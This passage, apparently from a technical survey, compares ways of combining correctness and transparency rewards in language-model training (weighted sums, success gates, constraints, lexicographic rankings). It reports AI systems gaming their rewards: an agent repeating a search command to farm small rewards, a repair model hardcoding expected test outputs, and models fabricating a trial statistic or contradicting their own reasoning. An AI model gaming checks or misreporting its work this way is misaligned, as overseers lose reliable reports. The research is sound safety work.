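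The scoring model was weak at judging reasoning. On 219 hand-checked pairs of good and bad reasoning, it scored the good one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It makes sense not to reward failed programs using such an unreliable score. But this isn't evidence against partial credit in general, because the soft gate left the correctness reward as pass or fail. A program that failed one test in ten could earn up to 0.9 for its reasoning but would get no correctness reward.

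### Penalties behind the gate

Verma's gate multiplies the penalties as well as the grounding reward, so an agent that fails after twenty repeated searches scores the same as one that fails after two. The penalties do lower the score of a correct answer. With an F1 of 1, the multiplier is 0.73, so a correct answer would score below a wrong one if the penalties exceeded the grounding reward by more than about 1.37. Sensible weights prevent this, but they can't make the penalties apply to failures.

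In a later chapter, on web agents, Verma instead recommends always applying penalties for unsafe actions, malformed tool calls and loops, and putting only extras such as efficiency behind the gate. The same division seems right for transparency. If a developer deducts reward for a fabricated citation or a false claim that the tests passed, the deduction should apply to failed work too, where a false report can do the most harm.

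### Other gates compared with sums

There is little direct evidence on whether a gate works better than a sum for transparency, apart from a test of weights against gates by researchers at NVIDIA. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *CTRL-RAG*. They trained models to answer questions from supplied documents. Their faithfulness reward measures how much the probability of a response falls when they remove a supporting document. If the probability barely falls, the model could have written the response without that document.

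A response can rely heavily on a document and still be wrong, so Tan and colleagues multiply the faithfulness score by a correctness reward of 0 or 1. They first rescale the faithfulness scores within each group so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is about 1. A correct answer with the lowest faithfulness score in its group therefore earns nothing, just like a wrong answer.

They compared the product with a sum for two versions of the faithfulness reward, one based on the most important document and the other on the average over all supporting documents. The faithfulness benchmark uses placeholders to stop the model from answering from memory.

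| Faithfulness reward | Combination | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important document | Product | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Most important document | Sum | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Average over documents | Product | 83.1 | 78.2 |
| Average over documents | Sum | 83.3 | 79.5 |

Tan and colleagues chose the product, which gave the highest accuracy. But the sum did better on the faithfulness benchmark in both comparisons, and slightly better on accuracy in the second. The differences are small, at most 1.3 points. They fit the idea that a sum teaches more faithfulness because it also rewards faithfulness on wrong answers, and they don't support a general claim that gates are better.

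Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, gate a reward for intermediate steps in problems that combine images and text. The program compares the result of each step with a validated solution to the same problem. The total reward is

$$0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{correct}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistent}})$$

where $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of steps that match, and $R_{\text{consistent}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. The format reward stays outside the gate, so a wrong answer can earn up to 0.10. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if they all do.

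With these weights and no gate, a wrong answer whose steps all matched could earn as much as 0.96, nearly three times as much as a correct answer with no matching steps. The gate prevents this by withholding the step reward from wrong answers, but a correct answer reached by an unusual, valid method still loses most of its reward.

Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 4.4 points for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, Li and colleagues did not test the reward without the gate, and their training also included worked examples and exercises in spotting errors. The gains are therefore evidence for the whole procedure, and how much the gate contributed is unknown.

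### When success is rare

A gate gives no reward for transparency until the model starts to succeed, which is known as the cold-start problem. With GRPO, a single success isn't enough either. Suppose that one response in a group of $G$ is correct and earns $R$, and the rest earn 0. Its advantage is

$$\frac{R - R/G}{R\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The reward cancels out, so the update is the same whether the one correct response is transparent or opaque. Transparency can affect training only if at least two responses in the group are correct. With groups of 16, that happens in about half of the groups at a success rate of 10%, and in about one group in 90 at a success rate of 1%. A sum of the two rewards has the opposite problem, because it trains the model on transparency alone when every response to a prompt fails.

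Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, show both problems in a 3-billion-parameter coding agent that had to fix real software bugs. Before reinforcement learning, the agent fixed 0.2% of them. In training, it could also earn small secondary rewards for well-formed tool calls. These rewards are unrelated to transparency, but they involve the same choice between a sum and a gate.

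When Sun and colleagues summed the rewards, the share of runs in which the agent submitted its work fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 steps. The agent had learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns, collecting a small reward each time. They then withheld the small rewards unless the agent submitted an actual change to the code. After 75 steps, it submitted in 93.8% of runs.

The agent still solved only 0.2% of the bugs. It changed the code before submitting in only 22.4% of runs, and about 71% of runs ended with an empty submission. An empty submission earned −1 and no submission earned −2, which probably explains most of the improvement. The gate stopped the small rewards from dominating, but the agent solved bugs too rarely to learn how from the reward.

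The choice of gate can also affect how quickly the agent learns. When Sun and colleagues required a complete fix before giving the small rewards, the agent's rates of submitting and of changing code improved more slowly than when they required only a submission. Requiring an intermediate milestone, such as a submission, can ease a cold start. So can supervised training on good examples first, which Sun, Tan and Li and their colleagues all used. Tan and colleagues also filtered the prompts for reinforcement learning, drawing 90% from questions the model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts and the rest from questions it always got right. Verma suggests giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

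Filtering and easier tasks both avoid problems that the model can't yet solve, so the model gets no direct practice in being transparent on them. Any transparency it shows on those problems has to carry over from easier ones.

### Answers that cheat the check

The gate opens when a response passes the check, and the check can be wrong. Tan and colleagues count an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so a response that names several candidates can pass. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time. Fan and colleagues found programs that passed their tests despite flawed reasoning, and a gate would reward the explanations for these. They also found programs with sound reasoning that failed over something minor, such as a missing import, and a gate would give those explanations no reward.

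A model has more to gain from deliberate cheating under a gate than under a sum. The program-repair model trained by Jia and colleagues learned to hardcode the expected outputs of the visible tests. If a gate depended on those tests and the transparency reward measured legibility, a hardcoded program with a tidy but false explanation could earn $1+\lambda$, while a clear statement that the model had found no fix would earn 0. With a sum, the honest statement would earn $\lambda$, so cheating would gain the model only 1 however large the weight, compared with $1+\lambda$ under the gate. A gate prevents large weights from favoring well-presented wrong answers that fail the tests, but those weights also increase the gain from fooling the tests.

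A transparency reward that detected the hardcoding would help somewhat. The total reward could be $1+\lambda$ if the model admitted the hardcoding in its reasoning and 1 if it concealed it. The model would then have a reason to cheat openly, but it would still get more reward for cheating than for reporting an honest failure.

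## Requiring a minimum level of transparency

Under a sum or a success gate, a model can make up for lost transparency with enough correct answers. With a constraint, the developer sets a minimum level of transparency, $c$, and looks for the most accurate model that reaches it, so accuracy can't make up for transparency below $c$.

Requiring a minimum level of transparency makes most sense when transparency guards against dangerous mistakes. Similarly, building codes require fire exits, and an architect can't trade them for larger rooms.

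A minimum is also easier to choose than a weight. A developer can decide that at least 80% of responses should be transparent without knowing how much this will reduce accuracy, whereas it is hard to tell from a weight of 0.8 how transparent the model will be. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) favour constraints partly for this reason in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When a behaviour either occurs or doesn't, the threshold is the rate at which the developer wants it to occur.

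### A weight that adjusts itself

The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \ge c$$

Reinforcement learning needs a single score to maximise, so developers usually convert the requirement into a penalty. The standard tool is the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

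which training maximises over the policy $\pi$ and minimises over the multiplier $\lambda$. At any given moment $\lambda c$ is a constant, so the model is learning to maximise $r + \lambda h$, the familiar weighted sum. The difference is that the weight now changes during training:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and the training code scores each one for $r$ and $h$.
2. The code updates the model to increase $r + \lambda h$.
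3. It computes the batch's average transparency $\bar h$ and sets $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - \bar h)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. The next batch uses the new weight.

The weight rises while the model misses the minimum and falls once the model exceeds it.

Suppose the minimum transparency is 80%. Of the four hypothetical policies, A (90% correct, 30% transparent) falls short of it and B (80% correct, 90% transparent) exceeds it by 10 points. A model can meet the minimum and be correct slightly more often than B by behaving like A on one response in six and like B on the rest. Its transparency is then $\tfrac16 \times 30 + \tfrac56 \times 90 = 80\%$, and it is correct $\tfrac16 \times 90 + \tfrac56 \times 80 = 81.7\%$ of the time. The multiplier at this solution is 1/6, which is also the weight on transparency at which A and B tie under a sum. This means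 that raising the minimum by one point would lower correctness by a sixth of a point.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the model switches at once to whichever policy scores higher. While $\lambda$ is below 1/6, the model behaves like A and misses the minimum by 50 points, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 per round. Above 1/6, it behaves like B and exceeds the minimum by 10 points, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 per round. Each step up takes five steps down to undo, so in the long run the model behaves like A in a sixth of the rounds and like B in the rest.

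A constraint on an average is therefore a weighted sum whose weight adjusts automatically. Like a sum with a fixed weight, it has trouble reaching policies that lie in dents in the Pareto front. With a minimum of 95%, D is the best of the four policies, but the loop would alternate between B and C as $\lambda$ crossed 4 and never settle on D.

The swings matter because developers release one model, and in the 80% example the last one could be A. Real models change gradually, so the swings should be smaller, but the final model could still miss the minimum. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) that the usual guarantee covers only the average of the policies and weights over training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a method with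 a guarantee for the final policy. A developer can also measure the transparency of the last few checkpoints and release one that meets the minimum.

GRPO adds a further complication. If the code adds up $r + \lambda h$ and then normalises the total, the effective weight depends on how much each reward varies within the group as well as on $\lambda$. Girgis and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to plan a car's path and required it to stay within the drivable area 99% of the time. The multiplier for this requirement rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target. When they normalised each reward separately before applying the multipliers, the model responded quickly. On difficult test scenes it stayed within the area 92.8% of the time, up from 88.7% before the change. Both figures are below 99%, and the loop enforces the minimum only on the training data.

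### Early uses in RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the two properties separately, because a refusal can be harmless but unhelpful. Dai and colleagues used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

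They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. In the second and third rounds of training they lowered the limit to −3, which left some margin for responses with above-average costs.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

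A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is a more direct test. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one property at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the self-adjusting weight, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, some fixed weight should have the same optimum as the constrained problem. Either adjusting the weight during training helps the model learn, or the best fixed weight was between the ones tested.

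Moskovitz and colleagues instead used constraints to keep training from pushing a reward too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either score alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They used the scores at which quality peaked as targets, adjusted for the correlation between the two scores, and trained the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2.

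Moskovitz and colleagues tried four variants. Of the best two, one required each score to reach at least its target, and the other required each score to match its target exactly. Both outperformed a weighted sum, even though they had picked its weights from ten trial runs. The choice of target mattered a lot. With targets 10% lower, performance levelled off sooner, and with targets 10% higher, the model raised the scores into the range where they no longer tracked quality.

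The same reasoning applies to a transparency score that comes from a fallible judge. Once the model meets the minimum, the weight on the score falls and the model gains little from raising the score further. But if the minimum is higher than the model can honestly reach, the weight keeps rising, and so does the reward for fooling the judge.

### A minimum for faithful reasoning

Constrained training of language models still focuses mostly on limiting harm. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions deception, toxicity and privacy violations as things a developer could limit. But little work sets an explicit minimum for honesty or truthfulness and trains a model to meet it.

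The closest example is *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), which first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images correctly and in the right format. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model's reasoning reached the answer "lamp", but its final answer was "box".

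They then set three minimum requirements. The reasoning had to lead to the stated answer in at least 95% of cases, at least 95% of its claims about the image had to be accurate, and the boxes the model drew around objects had to score at least 0.7 for overlap with the correct ones. Each requirement had its own multiplier, which started at 1 and could rise to 5. Judge models scored the first two requirements, and the code normalised every reward separately.

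| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning contradicts answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Sum, normalised as one reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Product, normalised as one reward | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separately normalised, weights fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Separately normalised, self-adjusting weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The constraint, in the last row, improves accuracy by less than a point over the fixed weights and slightly increases contradictions. Kancheti and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to separate normalisation. The sum and the product in the table also left out the reward for accurate claims, so the comparison with them is not quite fair. With fixed weights, the method no longer imposes a constraint. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges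 this about its own reward, which it derives from a Lagrangian with fixed weights.

The minimums for consistency and accurate claims applied only to correct answers, because the model could otherwise have met them with wrong answers that were coherent and described the image well. Even so, consistency seems to have carried over to wrong answers. The final model was wrong on about 33% of questions and contradicted itself on only 1.7%, so at most about 5% of its wrong answers were inconsistent.

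The requirement for accurate claims was harder to meet. On the benchmarks, a different judge model rated 86.0% of the claims as accurate, up from 72.7% without the constraints but short of the 95% minimum.

### What an average can hide

The 86.0% is an average, and the figure for MindCube, a benchmark that requires several steps of spatial reasoning, was 60.1%. Readers most needed to check the model's reasoning on MindCube, because it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, but its reasoning was also least reliable there.

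The main weakness of a constraint on an average is that, like a sum, it doesn't depend on which responses are opaque. In the worked example, the best mixture of A and B is wrong 18.3% of the time and opaque 20% of the time, so all its wrong answers could be opaque and it would still meet the 80% minimum. This can happen without the model deliberately hiding anything. Clear reasoning is often easier to produce on easy problems, so training may increase transparency there first and stop once the average is high enough.

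Developers could set a separate minimum, with its own multiplier, for each kind of case, such as failed responses or medical questions. This helps only with categories they can recognise during training, and a dangerous case may not look dangerous in advance.

Researchers working on harmlessness have tried to make the requirement stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and extends the method to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe only if its own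 cost is at most zero.

### Requiring transparency of every response

Taken literally, a rule that every response must be transparent rules out A, B and D and leaves C, which is correct 40% of the time. That is half of B's accuracy, given up to remove the last tenth of opaque responses. In practice developers use a milder rule, which pays the task reward only if the response passes a transparency threshold $t$:

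$$R = r \cdot \mathbb{1}(h \ge t)$$

This gate reverses the success gate. With pass-or-fail scores, it is the same as multiplying the two rewards, which favours B even though a tenth of B's responses are opaque. An opaque response gets no reward, and clear responses elsewhere can't make up for that, but the gate doesn't guarantee that every response is transparent.

The reversed gate has its own cold-start problem, because a model that rarely passes the transparency threshold gets almost no practice at the task. Suppose a model's responses are correct 30% of the time and transparent 10% of the time, independently. Then only 3% of responses earn a reward, and about 61% of groups of 16 have no rewarded responses. With the task reward alone, fewer than 1% of groups would have none.

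A gate can define success correctly and still be a poor training signal. Girgis and colleagues also ran into this problem with driving. When they used a reward that dropped to zero if the model broke any of four safety rules, the driving score on the first stage of the test fell from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612. Constraining the average rate of violations instead raised the score to 0.774.

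### The faithfulness gate in MedAgent-R1

The medical model MedAgent-R1, whose accuracy and evidence scores at different weights appear in the section on sums, has a gate of this kind. Chen and colleagues start from the problem of maximising the chance of a correct answer, subject to the retrieved evidence supporting every claim in the explanation. They call this problem intractable to solve directly because the check for support is not differentiable. This reason is unconvincing because policy-gradient methods don't differentiate the reward, and Kancheti and colleagues constrain scores from judge models. A better argument for the gate is that it applies to each response, while the usual Lagrangian method controls only an average across responses.

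As before, the faithfulness reward $h$ is the average support score if every claim scores above 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise, so nine well-supported claims can't offset a fabricated tenth. A claim that cites several passages gets the score of the one that supports it best. Leaving out two smaller terms for good searching, the total is

$$R = r \cdot \mathbb{1}(h > 0) + 0.5\,h$$

If all the claims pass with an average of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1.45 and a wrong one 0.45. If any claim fails, both earn −0.25. A wrong answer with sound citations therefore earns more than a correct answer with a fabricated one. The opposite happened when Chen and colleagues removed the gate and kept the sum.

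Chen and colleagues eased the cold start with supervised training. Two stronger models produced 50,000 worked examples, and the team kept the 38,000 with correct answers, usable searches and well-supported claims. This training alone didn't keep the model faithful. When reinforcement learning then rewarded correctness but not faithfulness, the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. With the full reward, it fell to 4.7%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share was 30.5% without the faithfulness reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

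In one example of what the gate is meant to prevent, the model trained on correctness alone was asked about treatment for a diabetic patient with heart disease. It recommended the right drug but wrote that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial actually found 14% fewer such events and 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths. The model had never retrieved the trial. The model trained with the gate did, and it reported the 38% correctly.

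Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the gate and only 5.2 points for the model trained on correctness alone, so the first model relied much more on the retrieved passages.

However, the gate relies on a checking model that caught 84.2% of unsupported claims in a test on 200 hand-labelled pairs, so about one in six would pass. Chen and colleagues also caution that their method can enforce only that the evidence supports the claims, and a supported claim may still have played no part in the model's decision.

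## Ranking one objective above the other

A constraint requires the developer to decide how much transparency is enough. A developer who thinks one objective matters more can rank the two instead. A lexicographic order ranks policies by the more important objective and uses the other only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

The main argument for ranking is that some duties should never be traded for other gains. Few clients would want an accountant who occasionally falsifies a report but works fast enough to make up for it, yet a weighted sum always sets some amount of speed that would make up for a false report. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Asimov's laws of robotics, in which some duties always override others. There is generally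 no straightforward way to write such laws as a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser duty first. They also point out that we might want a policy to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can get, which makes it hard to choose a minimum level of safety to require.

Let $J_1$ be a policy's average score on the higher objective and $J_2$ its average on the lower one. From the set $\Pi$ of all policies, the order first keeps

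$$\Pi_1 = \big\{\pi \in \Pi : \max_{\pi'} J_1(\pi') - J_1(\pi) \le \varepsilon\big\}$$

and then selects the policy in $\Pi_1$ with the highest $J_2$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and a strict order sets it to zero.

### The four policies under a ranking

A strict order that puts the task first selects policy A, which is correct 90% of the time and transparent 30% of the time. An order that puts transparency first selects policy C, which is always transparent but correct only 40% of the time.

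A tolerance of ten points changes the result to B under either order, so two developers who disagree about which objective matters more would choose the same model. With the task first, the choice is between A and B, which are within ten points of the best accuracy, and B is more transparent. With transparency first, the choice is among B, C and D, which are within ten points of the best transparency, and B is the most accurate.

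| Tolerance | Task first | Transparency first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C |
| 5 points | A | D |
| 10 points | B | B |
| 35 points | D | B |
| 50 points | C | B |
| 70 points | C | A |

At 70 points the two orders have swapped their original choices. So "honesty comes first" tells us little about a model until we know the tolerance. (The table also includes D, which no weighted sum can select.)

The tolerance weakens the argument about trade-offs, though. If transparency ranks first with a tolerance of ten points, a model may give up ten points of transparency for even a tiny gain in accuracy.

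### Why ties are rare

Developers can't avoid this by leaving the tolerance at zero, because two models almost never tie exactly. Suppose two models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer tests each on 500 questions. They get the same score only about 3% of the time. The rest of the time, a strict task-first order picks the winner by luck, and transparency doesn't affect the choice. The gap between the scores is typically about two points, so gaps that exceed a smaller tolerance would mostly be noise. Even with perfect measurement, a model that was 0.01 points more accurate would win however opaque it was.

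With individual responses, by contrast, a pass-or-fail task reward often produces ties. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, sort the responses within each group by correctness, then by length, with shorter responses first, and then by a reward model's preferences. Two responses rarely have exactly the same length, so the method puts lengths into bins, which act as a tolerance. With bins of 200 tokens, for example, correct responses of 1,010 and 1,190 tokens tie, and the reward model decides between them. A correct response of 1,210 tokens would fall into the next bin and rank below both. A developer could use a transparency score in the same way.

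However, a reward that puts the task first when ranking individual responses may not do so when ranking policies. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weighted sum gives every correct response at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.5, so correct responses always rank higher. But training maximises the average reward, and B still averages more than A (1.25 to 1.05) because its many transparent responses make up for its extra mistakes. The sum ranks A above B, as a strict task-first order does, only when the weight is below 1/6.

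### Algorithms that follow a ranking

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms for agents that act step by step. In the value-based family, the agent learns a separate function $Q_i(s,a)$ for each reward, which estimates how much of that reward it will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Apart from occasional random exploration, it chooses an action as follows:

1. It keeps the actions whose $Q_1$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
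2. Among those, it keeps the actions whose $Q_2$ is within $\tau$ of the best that remains.
3. It picks at random from what is left.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and some standard conditions hold. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which is generally impossible to know in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the policy's long-run shortfall from the best possible value on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 100 times the tolerance.

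The policy-gradient family is closer to how developers train language models. The algorithm improves the first objective $K_1$ until it levels off at some value $k_1$. It then improves the second objective $K_2$ while requiring $K_1 \ge k_1 - \tau$, using the Lagrangian method from the previous section. In practice it does both at once, with a slower learning rate for the second objective, and each update follows

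$$(\beta_1 + \mu\beta_2)\,\nabla K_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla K_2$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are learning rates and $\mu$ is the multiplier that enforces the requirement. This is once again a weighted sum with a self-adjusting weight, except that the algorithm discovers the minimum during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that it inherits the convergence guarantees of the ordinary algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm only finds a local optimum, so does the lexicographic version.

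They compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in three simulated environments, ranking safety above reward.

- In CartSafe, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safe methods. The two policy-gradient versions avoided unsafe positions more aggressively and earned less than two of the constrained methods.
- In GridNav, where the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, the policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more. The value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned nothing.
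- In Intersection, where the agent drives through dense traffic, every method had about as many collisions as a random agent, but still learned to earn more reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve the first objective still improves the second. That would be much less desirable if honesty were ranked first, because a model that couldn't learn to be honest would keep getting better at the task.

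### Thresholds and their faults

A developer can also treat all scores above a fixed threshold as equal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain how this differs from a tolerance. A tolerance accepts any route at most 20% slower than the fastest, while a threshold accepts any route that takes at most 30 minutes. With the task first and a threshold of 80%, A and B tie on correctness, so B wins on transparency. This gives the same choice as a constraint whenever some policy reaches the threshold. If none does, the constrained problem has no solution, but the ranking still selects the policy that comes closest.

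Tercan and Prabhu show that earlier adaptations of value-based learning to thresholds and tolerances can fail on a very small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal worth $R$, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour that avoids bad tiles takes four. At the start, the direct route is worth $\gamma R$ and the detour $\gamma^3 R$, so the agent can take the detour only if the tolerance $\delta$ is at least $\gamma R - \gamma^3 R$. When the agent is next to the goal, stepping in is worth $R$ and wasting a turn is worth $\gamma R$, so $\delta$ must be less than $R - \gamma R$ to rule out wasting turns.

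If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the tolerance has to be at least $0.171R$ and less than $0.1R$, which is impossible. Both requirements can be met only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but researchers normally set it close to 1. A percentage tolerance doesn't help, because the agent can repeat the same permitted delay indefinitely and never arrive. These problems come from applying the tolerance at every step, so applying it to complete responses or whole policies should avoid them.

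Tercan and Prabhu's alternative uses policy gradients. It improves the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, and removes any part of the update that would damage the objectives above it. In two maze tasks where the older method fails, it found policies with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 training runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other, which is an improvement but not very reliable. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that this method and Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method both need thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. Their version also removes conflicting parts of the update, but needs no such tuning by default. They report that it beat both, though only in simulated navigation.

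### Rewards that are lexicographic in name

Some language-model papers use the word for rewards that don't enforce a ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that writes research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and a sound method. The other four cover layout, writing, innovation and length. If $P$ is the number of primary criteria a proposal meets and $S$ the number of secondary ones, the reward is

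$$R = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

According to the paper, the first case keeps secondary criteria from diluting the signal. But it also means proposals lose credit for secondary criteria as soon as they meet a fourth primary criterion.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
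| 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 6 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |

A proposal that fails two primary criteria can therefore score higher than a perfect one. Fixing one of those two failures lowers its reward from 7 to 4. The formula $5P + S$ would have ranked the criteria as intended, because meeting one more primary criterion would add more to the reward than meeting all four secondary ones.

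The model still improved. A different judge scored its proposals on 96 test questions, before and after one round of feedback. After feedback, 58% of the trained model's proposals had a sound method, compared with 39% of the untrained model's, and 35% dealt with risks, compared with 19%. The gain in feasibility was smaller, from 25% to 31%. The trained model beat Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary criteria.

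These gains are weak evidence about the effect of ranking. The trained model met an average of only about 1.5 primary criteria in first drafts and about 3.2 in revisions, so the reward was probably a plain sum of all nine criteria most of the time. In first drafts, writing improved more than any primary criterion, from 75% to 96%. *EvoIdeator* attributes weaker results on innovation and length to the priority on scientific rigour, but the trained model did better than the untrained one on innovation in both drafts and revisions, and only length got worse.

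Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*, also call their reward lexicographic. Their models list the relevant objects in an image before answering a question about it. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. One in the right format earns 0.1, plus up to 0.2 for listing the right number of objects and relations, and 0.5 for a correct answer. Only if the answer is correct can it earn up to 0.2 more for locating the objects accurately. The reward is a weighted sum with two gates. It ranks every correct response in the right format (at least 0.6) above every wrong one (at most 0.3), but as with any sum, training can still trade some accuracy for better object counts.

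### The case for putting the task first

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, rank correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third, arguing that a clear explanation can't make up for a wrong answer. Like a success gate, putting the task first also limits the damage from a transparency score that is easy to game.

Jang and colleagues first trained specialist models on particular rewards. A student model with about 30 billion parameters then wrote its own responses to mathematics problems, and the method checked each response against three objectives in order of priority. The first objective on which a response fell short determined which specialist the student should imitate for that response. A response fell short on correctness if it was wrong, and on the other two objectives if it scored below its group's average, so the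 method did not need exact ties to move to the next objective. The method also removed any part of a specialist's correction that conflicted with a higher-ranked specialist's.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| Sum, equal weights | 55.9 | 64.0 | 88.6 |
| Sum, 25 times the weight on correctness | 70.0 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
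| Success gate | 73.4 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Ranking | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The last two columns are scores out of 100. A judge model scored reasoning quality, which includes clarity. The ranking did best on its top two objectives. But the specialist that taught both objectives scored 74.4, 77.0 and 79.6 by itself, so the student barely differed from its main teacher. Adding the third objective raised conciseness by only 0.2 points.

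With five objectives and four specialists, the student improved on correct answers and correct reasoning steps, but ended slightly below the starting model on checking its own work and on efficiency. Jang and colleagues warn that strict ordering can leave the lower objectives with too little training signal. If 70% of responses pass the first check and half pass each of the next two, only 17.5% reach the fourth, so a transparency reward near the bottom of a long list could have almost no effect.

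### The case for putting transparency first

The task reward can be wrong, and transparency is partly meant to reveal when it is. A strict task-first order would rank Jia and colleagues' program-repair model, which hardcoded the expected outputs, above an honest one that passed slightly fewer tests. A strict honesty-first order would reject the hardcoding model because it concealed what it did.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops a theoretical version of this position. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing the task. Large gaps between the weights enforce the order. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a simple model of the decision to switch it off, and proves a limit on the probability of safety violations when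 the agent learns each objective imperfectly. The upper limit on the task reward matters. If the task reward ranges from 0 to 1 and every lie lowers the truthfulness score by at least 0.01, a weight above 100 on truthfulness ensures that no lie increases the total reward. If lies can lower that score by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is enough.

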